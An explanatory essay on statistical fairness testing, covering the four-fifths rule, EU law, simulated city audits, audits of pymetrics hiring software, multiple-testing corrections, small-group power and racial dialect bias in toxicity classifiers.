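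Each test therefore misses large disparities at some selection rates. If no group's selection rate is above 10 per cent, a system cannot fail the difference test, even if it rejects every applicant from one group. The ratio test is weakest when most applicants are selected. In the first row, a system passes the ratio test even though it rejects 2 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, ten times the rate.

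The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If the tester counts rejections instead of selections, the first row gives 2/20 = 0.10, which clearly fails, and the third row gives 95/96.5 = 0.98, which clearly passes. This reverses both verdicts, although every applicant gets the same decision. The difference in percentage points is the same size either way.

Neither form is right for every decision. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the first row means 180 more rejections in the less favoured group, and the third row means 15 fewer places. If the decision is whether to approve a basic bank account, almost everyone expects approval and a refusal does the harm, so the tenfold gap in refusals matters most. If the decision is who gets one of a few valuable jobs, a group with only 70 per cent of the other group's chance has good reason to complain, even though the gap is 1.5 percentage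 points. Raghavan and Kim say they could not judge such cases without knowing more about the procedure and the job, but they doubt that the highly selective process is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

### Why EU equality law sets no number

European law leaves this judgement to the courts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) examined EU non-discrimination law and European Court of Justice rulings in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* and found that legislators had deliberately avoided fixed statistical thresholds. The size of disparity required depends on the type of harm, whether it falls on a minority and whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned. Judges also decide, case by case, which groups to compare and what evidence to admit. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality".

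An automated test needs all of these choices before it can run. A developer who writes a measure and a threshold into code makes a decision that the law leaves to a judge, perhaps without realising it. This is why Wachter and colleagues conclude that automating fairness may be impossible under EU law.

Wachter and colleagues still think that judges need statistics. Courts have relied heavily on intuition because people usually notice when a person or a rule treats them badly, but someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that it treated others differently. Case-by-case judgement has also produced contradictory tests across Europe, and a developer with bad intentions could choose whichever measure makes their system look best. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that every case start from the same statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and that judges decide what the result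 means.

The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first among everyone and then among people who are alike in some way that legitimately affects the decision. Suppose an employer is filling two kinds of job, and groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants.

| | Applicants from A | Accepted from A | Applicants from B | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
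| Clerical jobs | 800 | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| Specialist jobs | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 280 |

Overall, group B makes up 60 per cent of the people rejected (720 of 1,200) and 35 per cent of those accepted (280 of 800), a disparity of 25 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.54, well below 0.8. The disparity disappears when the tester compares people who applied for the same kind of job. B makes up 20 per cent of both the accepted and the rejected applicants for clerical jobs, and 80 per cent of both for specialist jobs. The overall disparity arose because most applicants from B applied for the specialist jobs, which accept only 20 per cent of applicants.

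Whether this clears the employer depends on why the groups applied for different jobs. If recruiters had steered group B away from clerical work, comparing applicants within each kind of job would hide the discrimination. A person has to decide which characteristics are legitimate grounds for comparison. Unlike a single impact ratio, this comparison makes that decision visible, so a claimant can challenge it.

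European standards may soon give developers more detailed instructions. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit, to look for possible biases and reduce them, but it contains little on how to judge the evidence. To support the Act, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. Even the finished standard would be voluntary, but if the EU formally recognised it, providers who followed it would be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the final version contained a numerical threshold, providers would have a strong incentive to aim for it, as US employers did with 0.8.

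### Thresholds chosen by people outside the field

The people a system scores rarely have any say in its fairness threshold. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to judge the fairness of a system that rates people as good or bad credit risks. They worked with 1,000 records from a German credit data set often used in fairness research. Each participant chose which characteristics to protect, matched each one with a fairness measure, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

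Most of the participants' thresholds were stricter than those specialists use. Luo and colleagues give the special ​ists' thresholds as a 20 per cent deviation, based on the four-fifths rule, or a 10 per cent difference between groups. For foreign workers, the participants who chose equalised odds accepted an average gap of 3.2 per cent. For age, a popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a decision would stay the same if only the person's age changed. Its average threshold was 6 per cent. Half the participants said they wanted to leave some room for unfairness.

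These averages come from only five people for each combination. The comparison with 20 per cent is also loose, because the four-fifths rule limits gaps in selection rates and no participant chose demographic parity, the measure that compares those rates. They limited other things, such as how often a change of age would change the decision. Participants who combined measures of their own varied far more, with thresholds from 0.5 to 40 per cent.

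The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular threshold but better evidence against using the same one throughout. Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness measures for different characteristics, and they set a separate threshold for each pairing of measure and characteristic. Luo and colleagues also found that almost all participants wanted to protect characteristics that the law does not cover, such as whether an applicant had given a telephone number.

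### What happens when a threshold moves to another population

Even a carefully set threshold can fail when a tester applies it to a different population. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. They simulated cities so that they could decide whether a decision system was fair, which nobody knows for certain in a real city.

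Each simulated city has 800 residents. Every resident has a location and some recorded qualifications, and receives a decision, such as a loan approval or refusal. A protected group is concentrated in some areas. In the simplest fair cities, decisions depend only on merit and chance. In other fair cities, refusals also cluster in certain areas for reasons unrelated to merit or to the protected group, such as local risks. The researchers call this benign clustering. The unfair cities have benign clustering too, but among residents of equal merit, those who live where more of the protected group lives are more likely to be refused.

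The fairness measure compares pairs of residents with similar merit, after removing the part of their qualifications that location explains. A pair counts against the system if the resident of the area with more of the protected group gets a refusal and the other does not. The score is

$$T = \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,|\pi_i - \pi_j|\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair that counts against the system and 0 for any other pair. The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when two residents are closer in merit, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that someone living at resident $i$'s location belongs to the protected group. A pair therefore adds most to the score when the two residents are very similar in merit but live in areas where this probability is very different.

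Even a fair system scores above zero because some pairs fit this pattern by chance. Its score depends on who lives where and how likely each resident is to be refused, so it differs between cities.

The researchers simulated 2,000 fair cities without benign clustering to create a threshold that a regulator might publish for general use. They set it at the score that only 5 per cent of those cities exceeded, then applied it to about 500 fair cities with benign clustering and to a similar number of unfair ones.

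For comparison, they calculated a separate threshold for each city. They fitted a model of a fair system to the city's data, allowing for some clustering by area, and used it to generate 499 alternative sets of decisions for the same residents. The audit flagged the city only if its real score was in roughly the top 5 per cent of the scores for those sets.

The researchers ran both methods twice, once using each area's true composition and each resident's true merit, and once using estimates of these from the data, as a real audit would have to.

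| Share of cities flagged | Composition and merit known | Composition and merit estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities, borrowed threshold | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| Fair cities, own threshold | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities, borrowed threshold | 68.4% | 27.4% |
| Unfair cities, own threshold | 43.8% | 22.4% |

The borrowed threshold should have flagged about 5 per cent of the fair cities, but it flagged 21.0 per cent in the better-informed audit and 9.2 per cent in the more realistic one. The second figure is lower because estimation blurs the differences between areas and lowers the scores. Giving each city its own threshold brought both figures close to 5 per cent.

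This correction reduced the share of unfair cities caught in the realistic audit from 27.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. In the better-informed audit, the share fell by more than a third. Part of the borrowed threshold's gain came from flagging more cities of every kind, including fair ones.

The borrowed threshold failed because benign clustering makes a fair system's scores vary more between cities. By chance, the areas with more refusals overlap with the protected group's areas in some cities and not in others. Differences between cities account for 67 per cent of the variation in scores with benign clustering, compared with 8 per cent without it. The average score expected of a fair system hardly changes, rising only from 0.0424 to 0.0439.

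The borrowed threshold of 0.0441 gave the wrong result for two cities chosen as illustrations. City A is fair, but it was flagged because it scored 0.0468. A fair system there could easily score that high, since the city's own threshold is 0.0508. City B is unfair and passed with a score of 0.0405, which is above its own threshold of 0.0396. Raising the borrowed threshold to clear city A would make it even less likely to catch city B.

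Larger samples do not solve the problem. When the simulated cities grew from 400 to 1,600 residents, the borrowed threshold flagged 17.8 per cent of fair cities, down from 25.0 per cent but still more than three times the intended rate. Adding residents makes each city's score more precise without reducing the differences between cities.

All this evidence comes from simulation, with a threshold deliberately taken from cities that lacked one important feature, so it cannot show how often 0.8 misjudges real employers. But the impact ratio has a similar weakness, because it depends on the groups' base rates. In the hiring example, where the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, even a system that made no mistakes would fail with a ratio of 0.40. If the base rates were 50 and 45 per cent, it would pass with 0.90.

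### A universal threshold or one declared in advance

Fixed thresholds have advantages. An employer can check its own figures against 0.8 before anyone complains, and two auditors with the same data will reach the same conclusion. Nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results. The four agencies wanted a uniform federal position in 1978, after years of conflicting guidance. Wachter and colleagues worry about what developers would do if they could choose their own tests.

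The simulation also shows that an auditor could clear many unfair systems by trying several settings and reporting the most convenient one. Before calculating a city's own threshold, someone has to decide how much clustering by area a fair system may show. In the simulation, this depends on a grid laid over the city, and with a finer grid, more local variation counts as legitimate. In the better-informed audit, a three-by-three grid flagged 4.4 per cent of fair cities and 46.6 per cent of unfair ones, while a five-by-five grid flagged 3.2 per cent of fair cities and 14.6 per cent of unfair ones. When the model allowed no clustering, the audit flagged 15.9 per cent of fair cities.

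To prevent this, someone has to fix the threshold before seeing the results, though it can differ between systems. Jafta and colleagues propose using the same procedure for every audit. A regulator, advised by experts and the people affected, first declares which people count as comparable and how much variation between areas is legitimate. The auditor records these choices in a dated plan, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. The final report gives the verdict along with the results for slightly coarser and finer grids, so readers can see whether the verdict depended on the choice of grid.

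For the hiring system, the plan would name the groups, the measure, the decision cut-off and the fairness threshold, and give a reason for each. The team might allow a gap of 5 percentage points in true positive rates. If group B had the lower rate, about 10 more of its 200 qualified applicants would miss out on jobs than at group A's rate. People can debate whether 10 is too many more easily than they can debate a ratio that officials devised for another purpose. The team might still choose a ratio of 0.8 for some uses, but it would have to explain why.

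This approach is less predictable than a universal threshold and needs more statistical skill, which small employers may not have. They can still use 0.8 as it was originally intended, as a simple first check that leads to a closer look. A threshold declared early can still be too lenient, so someone other than the developer needs to approve the plan for high-stakes systems.

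## What averages and small groups hide

Every fairness measure is calculated over a set of people that someone has to choose. The average for a large, mixed set can hide a gap within one part of it, and chance can create or hide a gap in a small set. Both problems arose with the hiring software of pymetrics, a company that outside researchers have examined unusually closely.

### How pymetrics tested its models

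Pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company built a model for each job. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in that job played the games, and software learned to distinguish their play from that of a sample of past players. Applicants who played like the best performers scored highly, and the model usually recommended those above the 50th percentile.

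The models did not use race or sex as inputs. Pymetrics tested each model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. No model was supposed to go live until the lowest group's impact ratio reached 0.8 at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. The software searched for the combination of game features that predicted best while passing this test. If no combination passed, staff went back to the employer to reconsider which employees the model should learn from.

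Equal numbers gave every group enough people for a stable pass rate, but the bias group was a general pool of past players, who may have differed from the people applying for a particular job.

### What the auditors examined, and who paid

In 2020 pymetrics commissioned an audit from Northeastern University under a contract for $104,465, payable in three instalments. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, 2021) reports that the university received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on the result. Pymetrics could review the report before publication but could not edit it. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

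The auditors read the source code, the records of seven completed models and the full data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not train on demographic data. They then posed as a dishonest client and fed the software doctored employee data, but could not get a biased model past the test. They also approved of the human checks, which included a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

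That verdict covered only what the two sides had agreed to examine. The auditors had accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard and agreed not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance, or examine the company's yearly "back-testing", in which it recalculated the ratios on real applicants. Wilson and colleagues warned that they could not confirm the bias group resembled real job seekers, and named back-testing as the safeguard if it did not. The audit therefore gave good evidence about the pre-release test but very little about how the models treated applicants afterwards.

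A second audit, done to meet New York City's yearly requirement, did use real applicants. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers pymetrics' applications from 2022. The tool recommended 50.7 per cent of Black applicants and 55.4 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915, and the auditor passed it overall. Pymetrics ran the calculation itself, combining all the jobs in the data and leaving out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and sex. The published tables also contradict each other. The breakdown by race and sex lists 237,416 men, but the table by sex lists 197,821.

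### What happened at each job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. When the researchers pooled all the positions, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8, as earlier analyses had found.

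They then calculated the ratio separately for each position, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance. For the second condition they used a two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

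Here $s_1$ is the selection rate of the most selected group, $s_2$ the rate of the group being checked, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants in each, and $\hat p$ the selection rate of the two groups combined. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two rates, and the bottom is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. A gap counts as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. If two groups fixed in advance had equal chances, $z$ would be at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5 per cent of the time.

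| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested separately | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

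After the correction, 10.6 per cent of the positions tested showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants for each of these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group recommended at the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction.

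The study's biggest weakness is that about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count those applicants or test positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race. They are right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

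The researchers also could not measure how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have worked as well. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and many applicants lived outside the United States, where US racial categories and law may fit poorly. The researchers could not see employers' final decisions either, but they argue that an employer with thousands of applicants is very likely to reject those the software does not recommend.

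### How a total can hide a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers for two groups, the arithmetic could look like this:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
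|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.71, against A |
| Finance jobs | 360 of 600 (60%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.58, against B |
| Total | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the 0.8 test, even though the two groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are combined. A qualified person from group B who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the fact that warehouse hiring favors group B.

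Pooling can also hide a large gap in one job when the gaps in every job favour the same group. Suppose a screening tool is used for ten jobs, each with the same number of applicants from each group, and recommends 60 per cent of group A for every job. It recommends 57 per cent of group B for nine of the jobs and 36 per cent for the tenth. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.60 for the tenth job, but 0.92 when all ten are pooled. Such dilution probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after the correction.

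Pooling can also create a gap. In the example of conditional demographic disparity, the overall gap disappeared when clerical and specialist jobs were examined separately. A tester therefore needs both the total and the breakdown. Wilson and colleagues quote Pymetrics' instructions to staff to repeat the test for every combination of position and location. In its guidance, New York appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from different employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators instead require results for each position.

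### People rejected everywhere

Separate tests for each job don't show what happens to one person who applies for several. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone whose style of play scored poorly with one model could face the same disadvantage in their next application. In 42 cases, different employers were using the same model.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent, with each position rejecting the average 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent ($0.418^4$). Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and again found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. They did not find this excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications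 to 108 large US firms, which used a mixture of screening methods.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected by all of them, a figure based on only about 20 people. To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers ran a sample of applicants through hundreds of other pymetrics models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing among positions that similar people had applied to would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

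### What luck does to a group of 40

Breaking results down by job leaves fewer people in each calculation. Suppose an employer assesses 40 applicants from group B, and so many from group A that A's selection rate is known to be 50 per cent. The system is fair in the sense that each applicant from B also has a 50 per cent chance. On average it will select 20 of them, but it fails the 0.8 test if it selects 15 or fewer, because 15 out of 40 is 37.5 per cent and the ratio is then 0.75. If $X$ is the number selected, the probability of this is

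$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.5^{40} \approx 0.077$$

The fair system fails about one in 13 tests. In another 4 per cent of tests, it selects so many people from group B that A appears disadvantaged.

Now suppose the true ratio is 0.7, so that each applicant from B has only a 35 per cent chance. The system still passes whenever it happens to select 16 or more of the 40, which it does 31 per cent of the time. The errors become more frequent when the employer is more selective and less frequent when the group is larger:

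| | 40 people in group B | 400 people in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's rate is 50%: fair system fails | 7.7% | under 0.01% |
| Group A's rate is 50%: system with a true ratio of 0.7 passes | 31% | 2% |
| Group A's rate is 20%: fair system fails | 29% | 2% |
| Group A's rate is 20%: system with a true ratio of 0.7 passes | 32% | 14% |

These figures count only apparent disadvantage to group B, and they are slightly optimistic, because in practice group A's rate is also an estimate.

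Requiring statistical significance as well reduces false alarms but causes the test to miss more real problems. With 40 people and a 50 per cent rate for group A, the gap is significant only if the system selects 13 or fewer people from B. The fair system then fails 1.9 per cent of the time instead of 7.7 per cent, but the system with a true ratio of 0.7 now passes 56 per cent of the time.

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Here it is 44 per cent. To raise it to 80 per cent, a common target in research, the employer would need about 85 people from group B, or about 320 if it selected only 20 per cent of group A.

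Statistical power also affects how to read the pymetrics results. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with roughly 170 at the other positions tested. The positions with more applicants may have had worse gaps, but the test was also more likely to detect a gap there. A position with few applicants may have passed because the test had too little data to detect a gap.

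### Why intersecting groups are harder to test

A system can treat women and men equally, and Black and white applicants equally, while treating Black women badly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the system selects 40 per cent of Black women and white men but 60 per cent of Black men and white women. The selection rate is then 50 per cent for each sex and each race. Only a test that combines sex and race will show that the system selects Black women at two-thirds the rate of Black men.

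Each added characteristic divides the sample again. Of 2,000 applicants, 200 might be Black, 100 of those might be women, and 20 of those women might be over 50. If the fairness measure is equal opportunity, which covers only qualified people, perhaps 10 remain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports similar numbers for commonly used data sets. A sample of 4,522 people from US census data, divided by four characteristics, produced 228 groups averaging about 20 members. Only about 5 members of each group had the positive outcome that equal opportunity requires.

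In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how extreme the results for a small group must be to show a statistically significant disadvantage. If the system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 shows a significant disadvantage only when at least 9 of its members are rejected. If the system rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, as employers often do for sought-after jobs, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

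In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues could also test fewer positions when the group was smaller, with 772 for Black applicants but only about 660 for Black women. Of Black women's applications, 43.8 per cent went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 25.9 per cent for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. When there are more and smaller groups, that highest rate is more likely to be high by chance.

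Law also discourages testing for combinations of race and sex. Pymetrics had told its auditors that it was interested in these combinations, but Wilson and colleagues explain that US regulators did not recognise them as groups. A company that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard no regulator required might have exposed itself to a legal challenge.

### Why many tests produce false alarms

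If a tester checks 20 groups that a system treats fairly, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent ($1 - 0.95^{20}$, if the tests are independent). At the same 5 per cent rate, 772 fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. Before correction, 136 positions failed for Black applicants, far more than chance would explain. For Hispanic applicants, 46 of 748 positions failed, not much above the 37 or so that chance might produce.

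Bommasani and colleagues addressed this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place $k$ with a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The tester then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that result and every one ranked before it.

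Suppose ten groups are tested. Five have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.045, and the other five have p-values above 0.05. Without the correction, the first five groups fail. With it, the limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three groups still fail.

Under standard assumptions, the correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to 5 per cent or less. Of the 82 positions reported for Black applicants, that means at most about four expected false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions reported for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6.

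The correction removes some real gaps along with the false ones. It removed 54 positions for Black applicants, and if luck accounted for about 39 of the original 136, at least some of those 54 had a real problem. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose one employer and investigate it. A false alarm would take up some of that agency's time, while a regulator that imposed automatic fines would have more reason to use the correction. The correction also depends on counting every test, so it is meaningless if a company checks 40 groups and reports only the best 5.

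### Intervals, adaptive tests and minimum sizes

The simplest improvement is to report how uncertain each result is. If an employer selects 15 of 40 people from group B and 50 per cent of a very large group A, the impact ratio is 0.75. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 per cent of samples, runs from about 0.45 to 1.05. The data are therefore consistent both with a system that selects the two groups at the same rate and with one that selects group B at half the rate of group A, which a reader who sees only "0.75, fail" would not know. An interval this wide does not settle whether the system should be released, so the tester has to decide in advance how the release pipeline will treat an inconclusive result.

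Ferrara and colleagues propose a test that adjusts to the size of the group. It counts the people selected and rejected in the group, and does the same for everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses a standard formula to calculate a confidence interval for the gap in selection rates. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which updates an initial assumption about the likely rates with the data and draws many possible values of the gap from the result. In both cases, the system fails if the interval for the gap excludes zero.

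They compared the adaptive test with a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points, using models trained on COMPAS and census data. They split each data set into training and test sets in 20 different ways. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed threshold indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the adaptive test showed insufficient evidence every time. For a large group in the census data, the fixed threshold missed a gap of under 10 points that the adaptive test identified as real.

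Users of the adaptive test must still decide how large a gap matters, because it tests only whether the gap is zero. In the New York audit data, the selection rates of men and women differed by 1.4 percentage points. With almost 450,000 people, that gap has a $z$ of about 9 and would fail the test, although the impact ratio is 0.975. In a very small group, a serious gap can pass. The Bayesian version also depends on its starting assumption, especially when there are few data. A sensible test would combine the interval with a fairness threshold, so that a system fails if the whole interval lies beyond the threshold and passes if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise, the result would be inconclusive.

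Many testers instead set a minimum size and leave out any group below it. The New York audit omits impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. One of these groups, people of two or more races, had 8,693 members and fell short of the limit by fewer than 200. With that many people, the selection rate is accurate to about one percentage point, so there was no statistical reason to omit the ratio, which would have been 0.96 based on the published rates. The same rule would accept a group of 10 in a pool of 500 applicants, so a minimum number of people makes more sense than a minimum percentage.

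Any minimum group size for testing leaves some groups untested. In the pymetrics study, 974 of the 1,746 positions had no test for Black applicants. Testers can cover more groups by combining several years of data for the same job or by combining similar jobs, though the combined data may again average away differences. Before release, testers with records of many past applicants can draw equal numbers from each group, as pymetrics did for its bias group. For groups that are still too small, the report can give the number of applicants and the number selected, and mark the group as untested. If a system rejects 8 of the 10 older Black women who apply for a job, the group is too small to determine statistically whether the system was unfair, but someone can read the eight rejected applications.

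## Why automated scores miss social meaning

Software can count rejected applications without understanding them, because a rejection looks much the same whoever applied. Tests of chatbots and content filters have to score language, which means interpreting each text before counting anything. That interpretation can depend on who is speaking, since the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend.

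Most automated scoring uses a toxicity classifier, a benchmark with fixed answers or a model judge. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled, for instance as "offensive" or "not offensive". It scores each new text, and texts that score above a cut-off count as toxic. A benchmark with fixed answers is a set of questions with an answer key, and software counts how many of a system's answers match the key. A model judge is a language model that grades the text. All three replace a social judgement with something a computer can process, which can be a poor substitute.

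### What a score is supposed to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the social sciences' distinction between constructs and their measurements. Toxicity, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. A tester has to measure something observable instead, such as a rater's label or an arrest record. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score measures the construct it is named after. One of the paper's examples is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of the need for care.

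Validity is different from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, on a model based on pupils' test results. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year. A perfectly reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing the word "queer" is consistent, but it also blocks messages from gay rights groups.

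Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The last column applies each aspect to a toxicity classifier.

| Aspect | What the tester checks | For a toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Do threats score higher than greetings? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Does it catch politely worded threats and ignore friendly swearing? |
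| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Does it agree with people who know the dialect? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Does it rise with the writer's dialect? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Do high-scoring comments drive readers away? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded expectations? | Do people who report more abuse receive higher-scoring messages? |
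| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Whose posts disappear? |

Convergent validity can mislead, since two scores may agree only because they share a mistake. For example, risk tools that all count arrests as crimes will agree with one another. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity still gets little attention in AI evaluation.

### How classifiers learned to flag a dialect

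A well-known failure of this kind involves African American English, a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective, a toxicity classifier made by Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and the dialect version, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95 per cent, although speakers of the dialect do not consider the phrase toxic.

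To find out where such scores come from, the researchers trained classifiers of their own on two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. For the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the results were:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
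| False positive rate for "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| False positive rate for "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in the dialect, yet it labelled almost half of the inoffensive ones as offensive. Both could be true because the test contained few inoffensive tweets in the dialect. The classifier got 46.3 per cent of these wrong but only 5.7 per cent of all the dialect tweets, so the inoffensive ones made up at most about 12 per cent (5.7/46.3). The collection started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, which probably brought in dialect tweets mainly when they contained a listed word. Comparing accuracy by group would have made the classifier seem to favour speakers of the dialect.

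In the larger collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the false positive rate for "abusive" was 26.0 per cent for the dialect and 4.5 per cent for white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter data sets.

These rates treat the crowd workers' labels as correct, but the labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets, collecting five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. Some raters saw only the text, some were also told the tweet's likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5 per cent of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1 per cent among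 raters told the likely dialect and 30.1 per cent among those told to consider race.

The words were identical, so the change came from what raters knew or had in mind about the speaker. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the raters were white. Even so, a classifier trained on labels from people who saw only the text will learn their misreadings as properties of the words.

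### What later audits found

Perspective API will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have used it to measure abuse on social platforms and the toxicity of language models, sometimes treating its scores as ground truth.

Its competitors have had similar faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black". They often flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which challenges hate and may repeat its wording. They also missed much of the hate speech that contained no slur.

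On a largely machine-written set of veiled hate speech and harmless texts, Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful texts and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Google's own service missed 35.5 per cent of the hateful texts but flagged 39.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of those 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

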